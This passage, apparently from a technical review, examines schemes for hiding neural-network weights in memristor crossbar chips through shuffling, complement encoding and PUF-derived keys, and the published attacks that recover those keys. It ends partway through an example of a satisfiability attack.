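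| Setting | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 86.58% | 91.21% | 93.27% | 79.88% |
| One key for all layers, 2-line networks | 24.77% | 15.94% | 12.82% | 9.99% |
| One key for all layers, 4-line networks | 10.45% | 10.02% | 9.88% | 10.00% |
| One key for all layers, 256-line networks | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| A key for each layer, 2-line networks | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

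A 2-line network can only swap two neighbours or leave them alone, so every row stays within one place of its correct position. Even this ruined the neural networks' accuracy, but the correct order can still be easy to find. Zou and colleagues themselves estimate that breaking AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-18 would take about 2^13 (roughly 8,000) trials when all layers share one key and use 2-line networks.

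TDPP's method of restoring the outputs does not work for every column order. The chip reverses the list of outputs, sends it through the same Benes network with the same key, and reverses it again. This works for the column order in the 4 × 4 example, but if the key swaps only the first two of four outputs, the procedure returns them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. The owner can avoid the error by storing the columns in the order that the procedure undoes. Alternatively, the chip can load the switch settings in mirror order, with the last column of switches' settings in the first column and so on, which undoes any shuffle.

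The exact reversal creates a new danger if all the layers use the same key for both rows and columns. Each layer's columns are then in the same order as the next layer's rows, so the hidden layers fit together without the key, as they do when neurons are reordered. Only the first inputs and final outputs remain out of order. This probably didn't happen in the simulation, because many of the stolen networks scored exactly 10.00%, which is what a network scores on CIFAR-10 if it puts every picture in the same class. A designer can rule out the problem by using separate keys for rows and columns.

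A matrix smaller than its crossbar can reveal part of the shuffle order because it leaves some rows empty. Suppose a matrix with two rows goes into a four-row crossbar, and the shuffle moves them to rows 2 and 4. The thief can tell from the empty rows which positions the real ones occupy, so only 2! × 2! = 4 of the 24 orders remain possible. If other layers use the same key, this narrows down their order too.

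To prevent this, Zou and colleagues store the real rows next to each other and record their proper positions in a short list, here 0, 1, 0, 1. The list is as sensitive as the key, so the chip must keep it in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They chose not to fill the empty cells with fake weights, because the extra currents could add noise.

### Swapping rows in threes

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes a keyed permutor between the inputs and the rows of the crossbar. The key determines which row each input activates, and the circuit rearranges the rows in groups of three. The paper also describes watermark columns for proving ownership, which don't hide the weights.

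Rahman and Burleson put the number of keys at about 2^109 for a 128 × 128 array. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches 42 groups of three rows, each with six possible orders, since 6^42 is about 2^109. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 2^716 possible orders of 128 rows. Trying 2^109 keys is still infeasible, but if the groups are fixed, a thief who can test each group separately has only 42 × 6 = 252 cases to check.

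The simulations covered the circuit at 45, 22 and 7 nanometres, with arrays of up to 256 × 128 cells. They were meant to measure the circuit's speed and power use, so the weights were preset rather than trained. There is therefore no wrong-key accuracy to compare with the other schemes.

### What a shuffled matrix still shows

Moving a row or column doesn't change the values in it. In the 4 × 4 example, the row with 3, 9, 0 and 14 still contains those numbers after the columns have moved, and column D still contains 1, 6, 14 and 15. A thief can still see how large the weights are, how many are zero and which neurons have the strongest connections. Unlike complement encoding, shuffling doesn't hide the signs of the weights either.

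The values in a row can identify it even after the rows are shuffled. Many owners start from a public network and retrain it for their own task. If retraining changed the weights only slightly, a thief can compare each stolen row with the rows of the public network and recover the order without trying any keys. If the columns have moved too, the thief can sort the values in each row by size before comparing them. Image filters also tend to change smoothly from one pixel to the next, which may help a thief reassemble the first layer by matching neighbouring values.

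A thief with some labelled examples could also put a matrix between two stolen layers and train only that matrix to connect them. For 128 neurons, the matrix has 16,384 entries, far fewer than the number of weights in most of these networks. None of the accuracy tests above covers a thief who matches rows or retrains in this way.

Combining methods makes the rows harder to recognise. Rajendran and colleagues, for example, both move rows and flip signs. But if the key flips all the signs in a row together, a thief can compare both the row and its negative with a known network, which only doubles the work.

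### Shuffling bits instead of whole weights

Shuffling the bits of a weight separately can hide its value as well as its position. In the earlier example with two bits per cell, one crossbar stored the upper halves of 3, 12 and 7 as 0, 3 and 1, and another stored the lower halves as 3, 0 and 3. If the owner rearranges only the upper halves, to 3, 1 and 0, a thief who combines the halves row by row reads 15, 4 and 3.

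The chip sends the inputs 1, 3 and 2 to the upper crossbar and gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, the same as before. The lower crossbar still receives 2, 1 and 3 and returns 15. The combined result is again 4 × 6 + 15 = 39.

In earlier work, Zhao, Zhang and Yang hid the values themselves by storing weights as long streams of bits and scrambling segments of each stream.

OmniGuard, from Peking University, uses what its designers call a bit-grained shuffle. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard* (August 2026) reports that Benes networks carry out the shuffle and that the crossbar can still compute with the shuffled data. OmniGuard encrypts off-chip weights with an AES engine that runs in a resistive RAM array. The designers separated the two kinds of protection after mapping accelerators and the attacks on them as graphs. RRAM-Info doesn't report how accurate a stolen network is without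 the key, or how far a bit can move from its original place.

How much a bit-level shuffle hides depends on where the bits can move. If they move only within their own weight, the weight keeps the same number of 1s, so 3 (0011) can become 5, 6, 9, 10 or 12, but 0 and 15 never change. If whole rows of bits move within each crossbar, as in the example with upper and lower halves, each column keeps the same number of 1s in every bit position.

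A thief may also be able to work out which rows of bits belong together. With an offset of 128, an 8-bit weight between −64 and 63 is stored as a number from 64 to 191, whose top two bits are always 01 or 10. Most weights in a trained network fall in this range. Suppose the top bits are in one crossbar and the next bits in another, and the rows of each are shuffled separately. Two rows that belong together would differ in almost all of their 256 columns, while two unrelated rows would differ in about half, so a thief could match them. The owner can prevent this by also shuffling the bits within each column in a different order, but the cells in a crossbar row share a single input, so the chip would have to read the columns separately.

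## Create and keep the key

With encoding and shuffling, a designer has to hide a key instead of millions of weights. The key is smaller than the network but can still be large. A 256-line Benes network needs a 1,920-bit key. Complement encoding with one key bit for every 32 weights would need two million bits for a network that filled TetraMem's MLX300. Papers on these schemes often say little about where the key bits come from. *PUFiM*, a design that combines in-memory computing with a PUF, criticises earlier work for leaving the origin of the keys unclear and unprotected.

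### Store the key or regenerate it

Zou and colleagues keep the key for complement encoding in tamper-proof memory. This is reasonable only if the designer builds that memory differently from the crossbar, for example with shielding and sensors that trigger an erase when someone opens the package. A key of a few kilobytes is much cheaper to protect this way than a whole crossbar.

A PUF derives the key from manufacturing variation each time the chip starts, so no digital copy has to stay on the chip. The designer assumes that the attacker can't measure the variation or intercept the key in use, and that the circuit will produce the same key for the life of the device. Rajendran and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly, describing an attacker who can read all the stored weights but has no access to the PUF or its responses.

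Neither method stops a thief from running a stolen chip, because the chip fetches or regenerates its key for anyone who supplies power. Preventing that requires part of the secret to come from outside the chip. Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the shuffle order in the cloud and sending it to the chip's SRAM once the user or chip has proved its identity. The device then needs a connection at every start, so it loses some of the benefit of having weights ready as soon as the power comes on.

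| Source of the key | What stays on the chip without power | Who can run a stolen chip | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof memory | The key | Anyone | The attacker can read the crossbar but not this memory |
| PUF | The physical variation behind the key | Anyone | The attacker cannot measure the variation, and the response is repeatable |
| Server, with SRAM on the chip | No key | Only users the server accepts | The device can reach the server, and the server checks identities properly |

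### How a memristor PUF makes bits

During manufacturing, the conducting path in each resistive RAM cell forms in a slightly different place and shape. The simplest memristor PUFs compare neighbouring cells, according to *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* (Zhong, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The chip puts both cells in their high-resistance state and outputs 1 if the left cell conducts at least as well as the right, and 0 otherwise. For example, conductances of 5.2 and 3.8 microsiemens give a 1, but the pair in the same position on another chip might measure 4.1 and 4.9, which gives a 0. If each cell belongs to only one pair, a 256-bit response takes 512 cells.

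Other designs compare each cell's current with the median of the array, or compare the total currents of groups of cells. The choice of cells is the challenge, and the resulting bits are the response. One 12 × 12 array in the review allows 4,095 selections of rows and 400 pairings of column groups, or about 1.64 million challenges. A PUF with a huge number of challenges is called "strong" and suits repeated identity checks. A key needs only a "weak" PUF, which has a few fixed challenges. The 1.64 million responses would not make a 1.64-million-bit key, because they all depend on the same 144 cells.

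Designers judge uniqueness by the share of bits that differ between two chips, which should be close to 50%. *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* (2025) describes a resistive RAM chip that computes in memory and contains its own PUF, whose share is 49.87%. Bits can still follow a pattern when the average share is close to 50%. Zhong and colleagues warn that the resistance of a crossbar's wires shifts the readings according to a cell's position, and that an attacker can learn such patterns.

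Memristor PUFs are also vulnerable to an attacker who can read every cell. The conductances that determine a PUF's response persist without power, just as the weights do, so the attacker could read them and make the same comparisons as the chip to get the key. This weakens the argument in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, that nobody can read the key by switching off the chip and imaging it, because the chip recomputes the key from its physics. *A Highly Reliable Dual-Mode RRAM PUF With Key Concealment Scheme* acknowledges that most earlier resistive RAM designs store the PUF key directly in the cells.

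The remedy is to hide the pattern between uses. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Gao and colleagues in which one pulse puts all the cells into a high-conductance state, so that almost every bit reads as 1. An opposite pulse later restores the original pattern. Each start uses one of the cells' write cycles, which is tolerable if the device doesn't start too often. But if someone cuts the power after the chip restores the pattern and before it hides it again, the pattern stays in the cells. An assessor who assumes white-box access to the crossbar should therefore ask where the PUF's variation lies and when it can be read.

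### Correct the errors

A chip doesn't give exactly the same response every time. In the 32 × 32 crossbar that Park and Kim (2026) made for *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, the remains of the conducting path differ from cell to cell and stay in place, which gives the array a stable fingerprint. Electrons also become trapped near those remains and escape again, which makes the current jump at random. Park and Kim use the jumps to generate random numbers, but in a PUF this noise can reverse a comparison between two cells with similar conductances. Temperature, ageing, repeated reading and small errors in the sensing circuit can also reverse it.

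Suppose each bit has a 5% chance of being wrong. A 128-bit response would then be entirely correct only about once in 700 starts. Designers deal with this by storing helper data, which lets the chip correct the response without revealing the key. A simple version repeats each secret bit five times:

1. In the factory, the chip measures a five-bit response, such as 01101.
2. To store the secret bit 1, the owner writes it as 11111 and XORs that with the response. The result, 10010, is the helper data, which can sit in ordinary memory.
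3. At a later start, noise flips the third bit and the response is 01001. The chip XORs this with the helper data and gets 11011.
4. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip takes the secret bit to be 1.

With a 5% error rate, five repetitions would still leave about 14% of starts with an error in a 128-bit key. Eleven repetitions would reduce this to about one start in 1,300, but would use 1,408 response bits. Real designs use more efficient codes. Rajendran (2025), in *Secure Computing Systems using Emerging Technologies*, notes that PUFs made from conventional transistors need error correction to give reliable outputs. *Deep PUF* lists the extra circuitry and the non-volatile memory for helper data as drawbacks of error correction, and also mentions security defects.

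One such defect is a PUF's bias towards 1s or 0s. A thief who reads the helper data 10010 knows that the response was either 01101, for a secret bit of 1, or 10010, for a secret bit of 0. If 1s and 0s are equally common, the two responses are equally likely. If 70% of the PUF's bits are 1s, 01101 is the better guess because it has more 1s, and it will be right 70% of the time.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* estimates how many usable bits an array of N × M cells can supply:

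H ≈ NM[1 − h₂(p)], where h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a bit reads the same way again. When p is 0.95, h₂ is about 0.29, so each cell contributes about 0.71 bits. The study estimates a total of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for one tile. This is an optimistic limit because it counts one response bit per cell, whereas separate pairs give one bit for every two cells, and because it assumes all the bits are unbiased and independent. Eleven-fold repetition yields only 0.09 secret bits per response bit.

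### Stretch the key and load it

The corrected response is often shorter than the mapping requires. Rajendran and colleagues recommend a key derivation function, a cryptographic algorithm that turns a short secret into as many key bits as the chip needs. The longer key is no harder to guess than the secret, because 128 unpredictable input bits allow only 2^128 possible keys. Ovy and colleagues instead suggest reducing the number of key bits needed by using one key for each block of memory rather than a separate key bit for every cell.

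Error correction must come before key derivation. A wrong bit in a complement key normally affects only one block of weights, but if it passes through a key derivation function, it changes about half the bits of the derived key, and the network fails completely.

The owner also needs to know the key to encode the weights. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to arrange this for networks on industrial machines. The machine can encrypt the network itself, or the owner can encrypt it elsewhere using a database of that machine's PUF responses. The first method requires the unencrypted network to be on the machine for a while. With the second, a leak of the database would expose all the keys in it, and the command that read out the responses must not work after the chip ships.

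The helper data can reveal more than the key. Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypt a random selection of weights by XORing each with the PUF's response to a random challenge. They store each challenge with the position of its weight, so a thief who copies the file learns which weights are encrypted. Sparse encryption has to keep those positions secret. The method also decrypts the weights in memory before use. Doing this in a memristor crossbar would wear the memristors and expose the plain weights.

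In a third method, the owner chooses a random mapping key, encrypts it with the PUF's key and stores the encrypted key on the chip. The owner can then encode the weights without basing the mapping on each chip's response.

### Swapping and inverting a binary network

Rajendran and colleagues' October 2025 scheme for binary networks uses the PUF key to swap neighbouring rows or columns in pairs as well as to flip their signs. Suppose the first and fourth of four rows are flipped and the first pair is swapped. The crossbar then stores row 2, negated row 1, row 3 and negated row 4, in that order. The chip swaps and flips the inputs in the same way, so each product is correct.

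A layer with m rows needs m key bits for the flips and m/2 for the swaps. The network's first layer has 784 rows, and the next two have 512 each. All three layers have 512 columns. The table gives the simulated results with all three layers protected. The unprotected network has 96.74% accuracy.

| What the key does | Total key bits | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and swaps rows | 2,712 | 10.51% |
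| Flips and swaps columns | 2,304 | 10.22% |
| Flips rows and swaps columns | 2,576 | 9.67% |

To save key bits, Rajendran and colleagues let the first half of a layer's flip key also control the swaps. In the four-row example, the flip key 1001 would also supply the swap key 10. This saves a third of the bits, but a thief who works out that the first pair was swapped also learns that row 1 was flipped.

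A PUF key doesn't protect the weights well if the mapping is weak. An earlier version of the scheme used a 256-bit PUF key to swap only neighbouring columns. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) recovered about 85% of the key bits from the stored weights and a set of labelled images, without accessing the PUF.

### Reordering the significance of bits

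Parrini, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference*, obfuscate weights by reordering their bits. A chip that splits weights into single bits normally multiplies the partial results by 8, 4, 2 and 1 before adding them. When the owner has stored the bits in a different order, shift registers controlled by a PUF apply the correct multiplier to each partial result.

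Suppose the owner stores the weights 3, 12 and 7 (0011, 1100 and 0111) with the 1s bit first, then the 8s, the 2s and the 4s. A thief who assumes the normal order reads 10, 5 and 11. Inputs of 2, 1 and 3 give the following partial results.

| Stored position | Bit it really holds | Partial result | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1s | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Second | 8s | 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
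| Third | 2s | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Fourth | 4s | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | | | 39 | 58 |

The PUF uses ferroelectric transistors. Ovy and colleagues explain that identical programming pulses switch the ferroelectric material by random amounts, so currents differ from device to device. *Leveraging Ferroelectric Stochasticity and In-Memory Computing* describes an earlier design that used the same kind of variation to corrupt stored weights.

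Parrini and colleagues report that their design withstood every attack they tried and added less than 3% to the area. Its strength depends on how many weights share the same bit order. Eight bits have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so a thief could try them all if the whole network used the same one. With offset mapping, the top two bits of most trained weights are opposites, and a thief who spots that pair has only 2 × 6! = 1,440 orders left to try. Using separate orders for different parts of the network multiplies the number of possibilities, though the same clue would apply to each part.

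### RePACK and its count of possibilities

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data*, tested their scheme, RePACK, on a 40-nanometre resistive RAM chip. It uses an on-chip PUF and a method they call bipartite-sort coding to protect the network's inputs, weights and structure. They put the number of possibilities at 5.77 × 10^75 for a core with 128 columns. This equals the number of ways to choose 128 items from 256:

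256! / (128! × 128!) ≈ 5.77 × 10^75 ≈ 2^252

Sorting items into two equal groups would give this count and fits the name of the method. Suppose a key has one bit for each item, half of them 0s and half 1s. The owner stores the items marked 0 first, then those marked 1, keeping the original order within each group. With columns A, B, C and D and the key 0110, the stored order is A, D, B, C. Four columns have six such keys, which give six of the 24 possible orders.

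Chen, Han and colleagues, a rival group, count RePACK's possible keys differently in *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*. They list a 128-bit code and the number of ways to choose 64 items from 128, which is 2.4 × 10^37, or about 2^124. The two counts would agree if each of the 128 columns had two sortable parts, such as the positive and negative sides of a differential pair, and Chen and colleagues had counted only whole columns. Nobody could try that many keys under either count, so the difference matters less than whether a thief can place the items one at a time by looking at their contents.

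Sorting this way would also require a very stable PUF. If one bit changes, its item moves to the other group, and everything stored between the item's old and new positions shifts by one place.

### Fitting the weights to one chip's ADCs

Huang and colleagues propose retraining a network to suit one chip's ADC errors, which ties the network to that chip without any key bits. The errors arise because small differences between transistors shift the reference levels that an ADC uses to measure a column's current.

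The effect depends on the type of ADC. A 5-bit flash converter compares the current with 31 levels at once, using a separate amplifier for each, and the amplifiers' errors partly cancel out. A successive-approximation converter uses one amplifier repeatedly, so its errors are all in the same direction. Huang and colleagues chose the second type and made its transistors small to increase the differences between chips. But if the transistors are too small, retraining can't fully restore the accuracy on the intended chip.

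Each device needs its own retraining run. The chip processes 50,000 labelled pictures, a computer calculates how the weights should change, and the owner writes the new weights to the cells. One or two passes through the pictures are usually enough. For 10,000 chips, that means processing between 500 million and a billion pictures. Whoever does the retraining needs the training data and the unprotected network. Huang and colleagues argue that each chip needs retraining anyway to correct for its own variation. If a product would work well enough without retraining, though, all of this work is added by the protection.

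A thief who copies the weights to a second chip gets a partly working network and could likewise retrain it on a few thousand labelled pictures, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. The fingerprint therefore works best against a counterfeiter who has no suitable data. It also makes adversarial pictures designed for one chip less effective on others. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune* (2021), such pictures cut the accuracy of the simulated chip they were made for to almost zero, but other chips running VGG-8 stayed above 62%.

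*Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) builds the fingerprint into the network itself. A weak erase operation on commercial flash memory gives one layer conductances unique to the chip, and the network learns to work with that layer. A copy of the trained weights lacks the layer they depend on, but the owner again has to train a network for each chip.

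### When the key drifts, spreads or leaks

A PUF that works on the test bench may fail in a hot car or after five years. Zhong and colleagues describe a basic conflict in memristor PUFs, where more random cells tend to give less stable responses. A designer should measure the error rate at the device's temperature extremes and after accelerated ageing, and choose an error-correcting code that can handle the worst result. The chip can also store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key and read the PUF again if the hash doesn't match. Without this check, a wrong bit in a complement key would lower the accuracy only slightly, and the owner might blame worn cells. A thief could also use the hash to test guessed keys, so storing it is safe only if the key has too many possible values to try.

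If the PUF's response changes permanently, the chip can't recover its key. Dorfmeister and colleagues decrypt the network before replacing a part that the PUF depends on, then encrypt it again for the new part. If the old part has already failed, the owner has to start again from the original network. The ADC fingerprint has no helper data to correct for such changes. Huang and colleagues treat the ADC shifts as constant over time, so if the shifts change with temperature or age, the owner has to retrain the network.

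Tamper-proof memory avoids drift but makes it easy to put the same key in every chip. A thief can then destroy one chip to find the key and another to read the cells. With a separate key for each chip, the thief has to get both the key and the cell readings from the same chip. Separate keys also prevent a direct copy of one chip's cells from working in another. They don't limit the damage once someone has fully decoded a chip, because the other chips usually contain the same network.

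Even if the chip stores its key securely, it has to send the key to the circuit that uses it. In the complement-encoding design that Zou and colleagues simulated, each decoder serves about 16 columns, each divided into eight blocks of rows. A probe needle on one decoder's key wire could record about 128 key bits during a single pass over the crossbar. Shao and colleagues warn that an attacker can eavesdrop on XOR keys in the same way. They use PUF responses to mask the keys in transit. The circuit still has to remove the mask before using the key, so a shorter wire carries the unmasked key and needs protection.

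Chen and colleagues use the random variation among a chip's transistors as a key, so that key never has to be sent. On their 28-nanometre chip, each memristor is in series with a transistor, and the voltage at which the transistor switches on varies randomly. The owner adjusts each memristor until the current through both devices is correct, so its conductance compensates for that particular transistor. Conductances copied to another chip are paired with different transistors, and Chen and colleagues measured large errors in the results. Two digital keys, for the signs and the values of the weights, still have to be sent to the array. A thief who has those two keys and measures the cells through the original chip's transistors would get the correct currents.

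## Test whether the key can be recovered

Papers on secure weight mapping usually offer two pieces of evidence: a stolen network run with random keys does no better than guessing, and there are too many keys to try them all. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another passes both tests. It has 26! keys, about 2^88, and decrypting with a random key produces gibberish. People can still solve these ciphers by hand, because they can use how often each letter appears to work out the key one letter at a time.

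Wrong-key accuracy measures how well a thief does by guessing the key at random, the weakest attack available. It reveals little about whether a thief could work out the key from the stored weights. Designers of digital circuits met the same problem with logic locking, which adds key bits to a circuit so that it works only with the right key. *A TRAP for SAT* (Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues) describes locking as largely defeated for chips made in untrusted factories. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) concludes from the same history that key size alone is not a meaningful guarantee.

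The same gap appears in software schemes that disguise a language model's weights on a user's device. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports that an attacker who started from the disguised weights as stored did worse than one who ignored them and fine-tuned a public model, so the protection passed the usual test. But an attack called Collapse recovered the weights using information that leaked through the columns. On average, it performed 1.45 times as well as an attacker without the weights, compared with 1.46 times for an attacker who had the true weights.

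### Why one column at a time may fail

Zou and colleagues consider a divide-and-conquer attack on complement encoding. The thief tries both values of one column's key bit, keeps the value that gives the higher accuracy, and moves on to the next column. For n key bits, this takes about 2n trials instead of the 2^n needed to try every key.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the scheme is immune to this type of attack because accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays around 10% while most of the weights are still encoded. In their experiments, removing the protection from several columns, or even a whole layer, did not necessarily raise the accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly.

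The observation is plausible. On 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 10% has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, which would easily hide the effect of one correct bit among thousands. Wong and colleagues also describe their sign-bit encryption as a "group effect". But the argument applies only to a thief who looks only at accuracy and starts with most of the key wrong. Someone who has the stolen weights can run the network in software and examine every number inside it.

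### Recovering a PUF key from accuracy alone

Even the simple attack has worked against one scheme for memristor crossbars. Basak and colleagues used it against an earlier column-swapping design by Rajendran and colleagues, which has 2^768 possible keys when each of three layers has a separate 256-bit key.

Basak and colleagues assumed that the thief had read the stored weights and had 5,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits, but no working chip. The attack starts with a key of all zeros, tries both values of each bit and keeps the better one. A variant tries every combination of G neighbouring bits, which takes 2^G × 256/G evaluations of the network. The unprotected network was 96.45% accurate.

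| Bits tried together | Evaluations in one pass | Key bits recovered | Accuracy afterwards | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,024 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 8,192 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The thief doesn't need the whole key, since the network is nearly as accurate as the original with about 35 of the 256 key bits wrong. By comparison, random guessing would get half the bits right.

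The experiment made the attack easier in two ways. Swapping columns left the stolen network 54–58% accurate, far above chance, so each correct bit had a visible effect on accuracy. Basak and colleagues also used the same key for all three layers, so each correct guess repaired all three at once. The result shows that the figure of 2^768 was a poor measure of how hard the key was to recover, but it doesn't refute the argument by Zou and colleagues, whose networks fell to 10% accuracy.

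This result is also better evidence that the key leaks than that a thief would need it. Basak and colleagues report that a binary network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 pictures was only 59% accurate, but ordinary classifiers can exceed 90% on this dataset with that many examples.

### Fitting all the key bits together

A thief can avoid testing bits separately by adjusting them all at once. A key bit can only be 0 or 1, so the thief replaces it with a number t between −1 and 1. Under differential mapping, t multiplies the total from one block of a column:

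y_j = Σ_b t_jb ŷ_jb

Here ŷ_jb is the total from block b as stored. A t of 1 leaves this total unchanged, and a t of −1 reverses its sign. The thief keeps the stolen weights fixed and uses gradients, as in training, to adjust every t until the network's outputs match known correct answers. The thief then rounds each t to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, to get a key bit.

Under offset mapping, t instead mixes the block's two possible totals, the raw one and the decoded one:

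(1 + t)/2 · ŷ_jb + (1 − t)/2 · [(2^p − 1)X_b − ŷ_jb]

where X_b is the sum of the block's inputs. In both cases the fit can make progress while accuracy stays at 10%. If the correct class moves from eighth place to fifth, for example, the picture still counts as wrong, but the error that the gradients measure has fallen.

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested joint fitting on HPNN (Hardware Protected Neural Network) in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. HPNN uses key bits to reverse the signs of selected neurons' totals, as the decoder for complement encoding does under differential mapping, but HPNN's owner trains the network with the key already in place. The attacker had the weights and a working chip as an oracle, so they could use random inputs and the chip's answers instead of labelled examples.

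On a small network for handwritten digits, joint fitting recovered all 32 key bits in 2.7 seconds. With a 128-bit key, it recovered 87.6% of the bits, and accuracy rose from 7.5% with random keys to 58.5%. On two larger networks, it recovered only 55–59% of the bits, little better than guessing. Random keys had hardly reduced the accuracy of those networks, so the chip's answers contained little information about the key.

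These results are some evidence that a long key helps the defender. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier finding by HPNN's designers that repairing a network from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a new one. No one appears to have published a joint fit against complement encoding, and the outcome is hard to predict. The key is far longer than any Li and colleagues tested, but with blocks of 32 rows the thief has only one unknown for every 32 weights and already has nearly correct magnitudes for all of them. A designer can find out in software, before making a chip, whether the fit recovers the key.

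### Working through the network layer by layer

Li and colleagues had much more success with an attack that divides the network into layers and doesn't rely on accuracy. The attack uses the ReLU function, which many networks apply to each neuron's total. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

Suppose a thief reads a column as 5, −4 and 1, and the column is encoded, so the true weights are −5, 4 and −1. The attack on its key bit goes as follows:

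1. Find inputs that make the total exactly zero, such as 3, 4 and 1, which give 15 − 16 + 1 = 0. Reversing the signs still gives zero, so the thief can do this without the key bit.
2. Raise the first input to 4. The stored column gives 5, but the true total is −5. ReLU turns that into 0, so the chip's answer doesn't change.
3. Lower the first input to 2. The stored column gives −5, but the true total is 5. ReLU passes it on, and the chip's answer changes.
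4. Conclude that the column is encoded. A plain column would have produced the change in step 2 instead.

In a real network, changing one input affects many neurons. The attack therefore calculates a combination of small input changes that affects the chosen neuron but not the others in its layer. If no such combination exists, it uses the fitting method on the remaining bits. It then checks the layer by predicting where the next layer's neurons should switch on and looking for changes in the chip's behaviour there. If the check fails, it flips the least certain bits and tries again.

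This attack recovered every key bit in every test. The table gives a selection, with the random-key accuracy averaged over 16 wrong keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with random keys | Time to recover the key | Queries to the working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 seconds | 444 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds | 1,464 |
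| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes | 122,744 |
| Vision Transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1 hour 52 minutes | 95,808 |

The small digit classifier does very well on the usual test, since its accuracy with a wrong key is below chance, yet the attack recovered its key in about a third of a second. This is the clearest evidence that wrong-key accuracy is almost no guide to whether an attacker can recover the key.

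The attack would need further work before it could be used on a memristor chip. Li and colleagues used a software model as the oracle and could see its output scores precisely. A crossbar's noise and the rounding in its ADCs might hide very small changes in those scores. Returning only the winning class would also make the attack harder, though cryptographers have extracted the weights of small ReLU networks from class labels alone. For ResNet-18, lengthening the key from 64 to 196 bits increased the number of queries sevenfold. In the worst case, the correction step has to search every possible key for a layer.

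Complement encoding also combines the bits differently. With eight blocks in a column, the inputs that bring the total to zero depend on the key, so a thief would have to check up to 256 candidate positions for each neuron. Any learned bias added after the decoder has a similar effect. Li and colleagues argue that their method extends to schemes that alter individual weights, because each change affects only its own neuron in that layer, but they didn't test this. They recommend building key bits into the accelerator's computing units so that the bits depend more on one another.

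### When the attacker can see a layer's results

A chip may write each layer's decoded results to a buffer or return them in response to a debug command. No published experiment tests complement encoding against a thief who can read these results, but the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

The earlier column has a plain block of two rows and an encoded block of one. A thief reads the column as 3, 12 and 8. Inputs of 2, 1 and 3 give block totals of 18 and 24, which decoding would turn into 45 − 18 = 27 and 45 − 24 = 21. The thief adds one total from each block, decoded or not, and compares the four possible sums with the chip's result, which is 39.

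| First block | Second block | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 18 | Plain, 24 | 42 |
| Plain, 18 | Encoded, 21 | 39 |
| Encoded, 27 | Plain, 24 | 51 |
| Encoded, 27 | Encoded, 21 | 48 |

Only the second row fits, so one observation gives both key bits. A 256-row column with blocks of 32 rows has eight key bits, and therefore 256 possible sums. One or two inputs would normally be enough to identify the correct sum, and the same inputs can be used for every column. For 256 columns, the thief compares 65,536 sums with the chip's results instead of trying 2^2048 keys.

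Shuffling does no better. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, inputs of 0, 1, 0 and 0 return the second row, 12, 4, 8 and 1. The thief looks for those numbers in the stored matrix and finds them in the last row as 1, 12, 4 and 8. This shows where the second row was moved and how all four columns were reordered.

A thief without a working chip may find equivalent information in the stored data. Many networks use batch normalisation, which records each neuron's average total during training. If the chip stores these averages unencoded, the thief can run ordinary unlabelled pictures through the stolen first layer and keep the key bits that reproduce the averages. The thief can then do the same for the next layer. This attack is also untested, and it wouldn't work directly if the owner has merged the averages into the weights and biases.

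### The satisfiability attack

A more general attack, which defeated most logic locking, uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical conditions true. The attack also needs a working chip as an oracle. It chooses inputs for which the chip's outputs rule out many keys at once, so it doesn't have to test keys one at a time.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs and a separate key bit for each row. A key bit of 1 reverses the sign of the weight in its row. The thief reads the weights as 5, 4 and 1, but the true weights are −5, 4 and −1, so the correct key is 101. The chip returns 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. At the start, all eight keys are possible.

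| Inputs | Surviving keys that predict 1 | Surviving keys that predict 0 | Chip's answer | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
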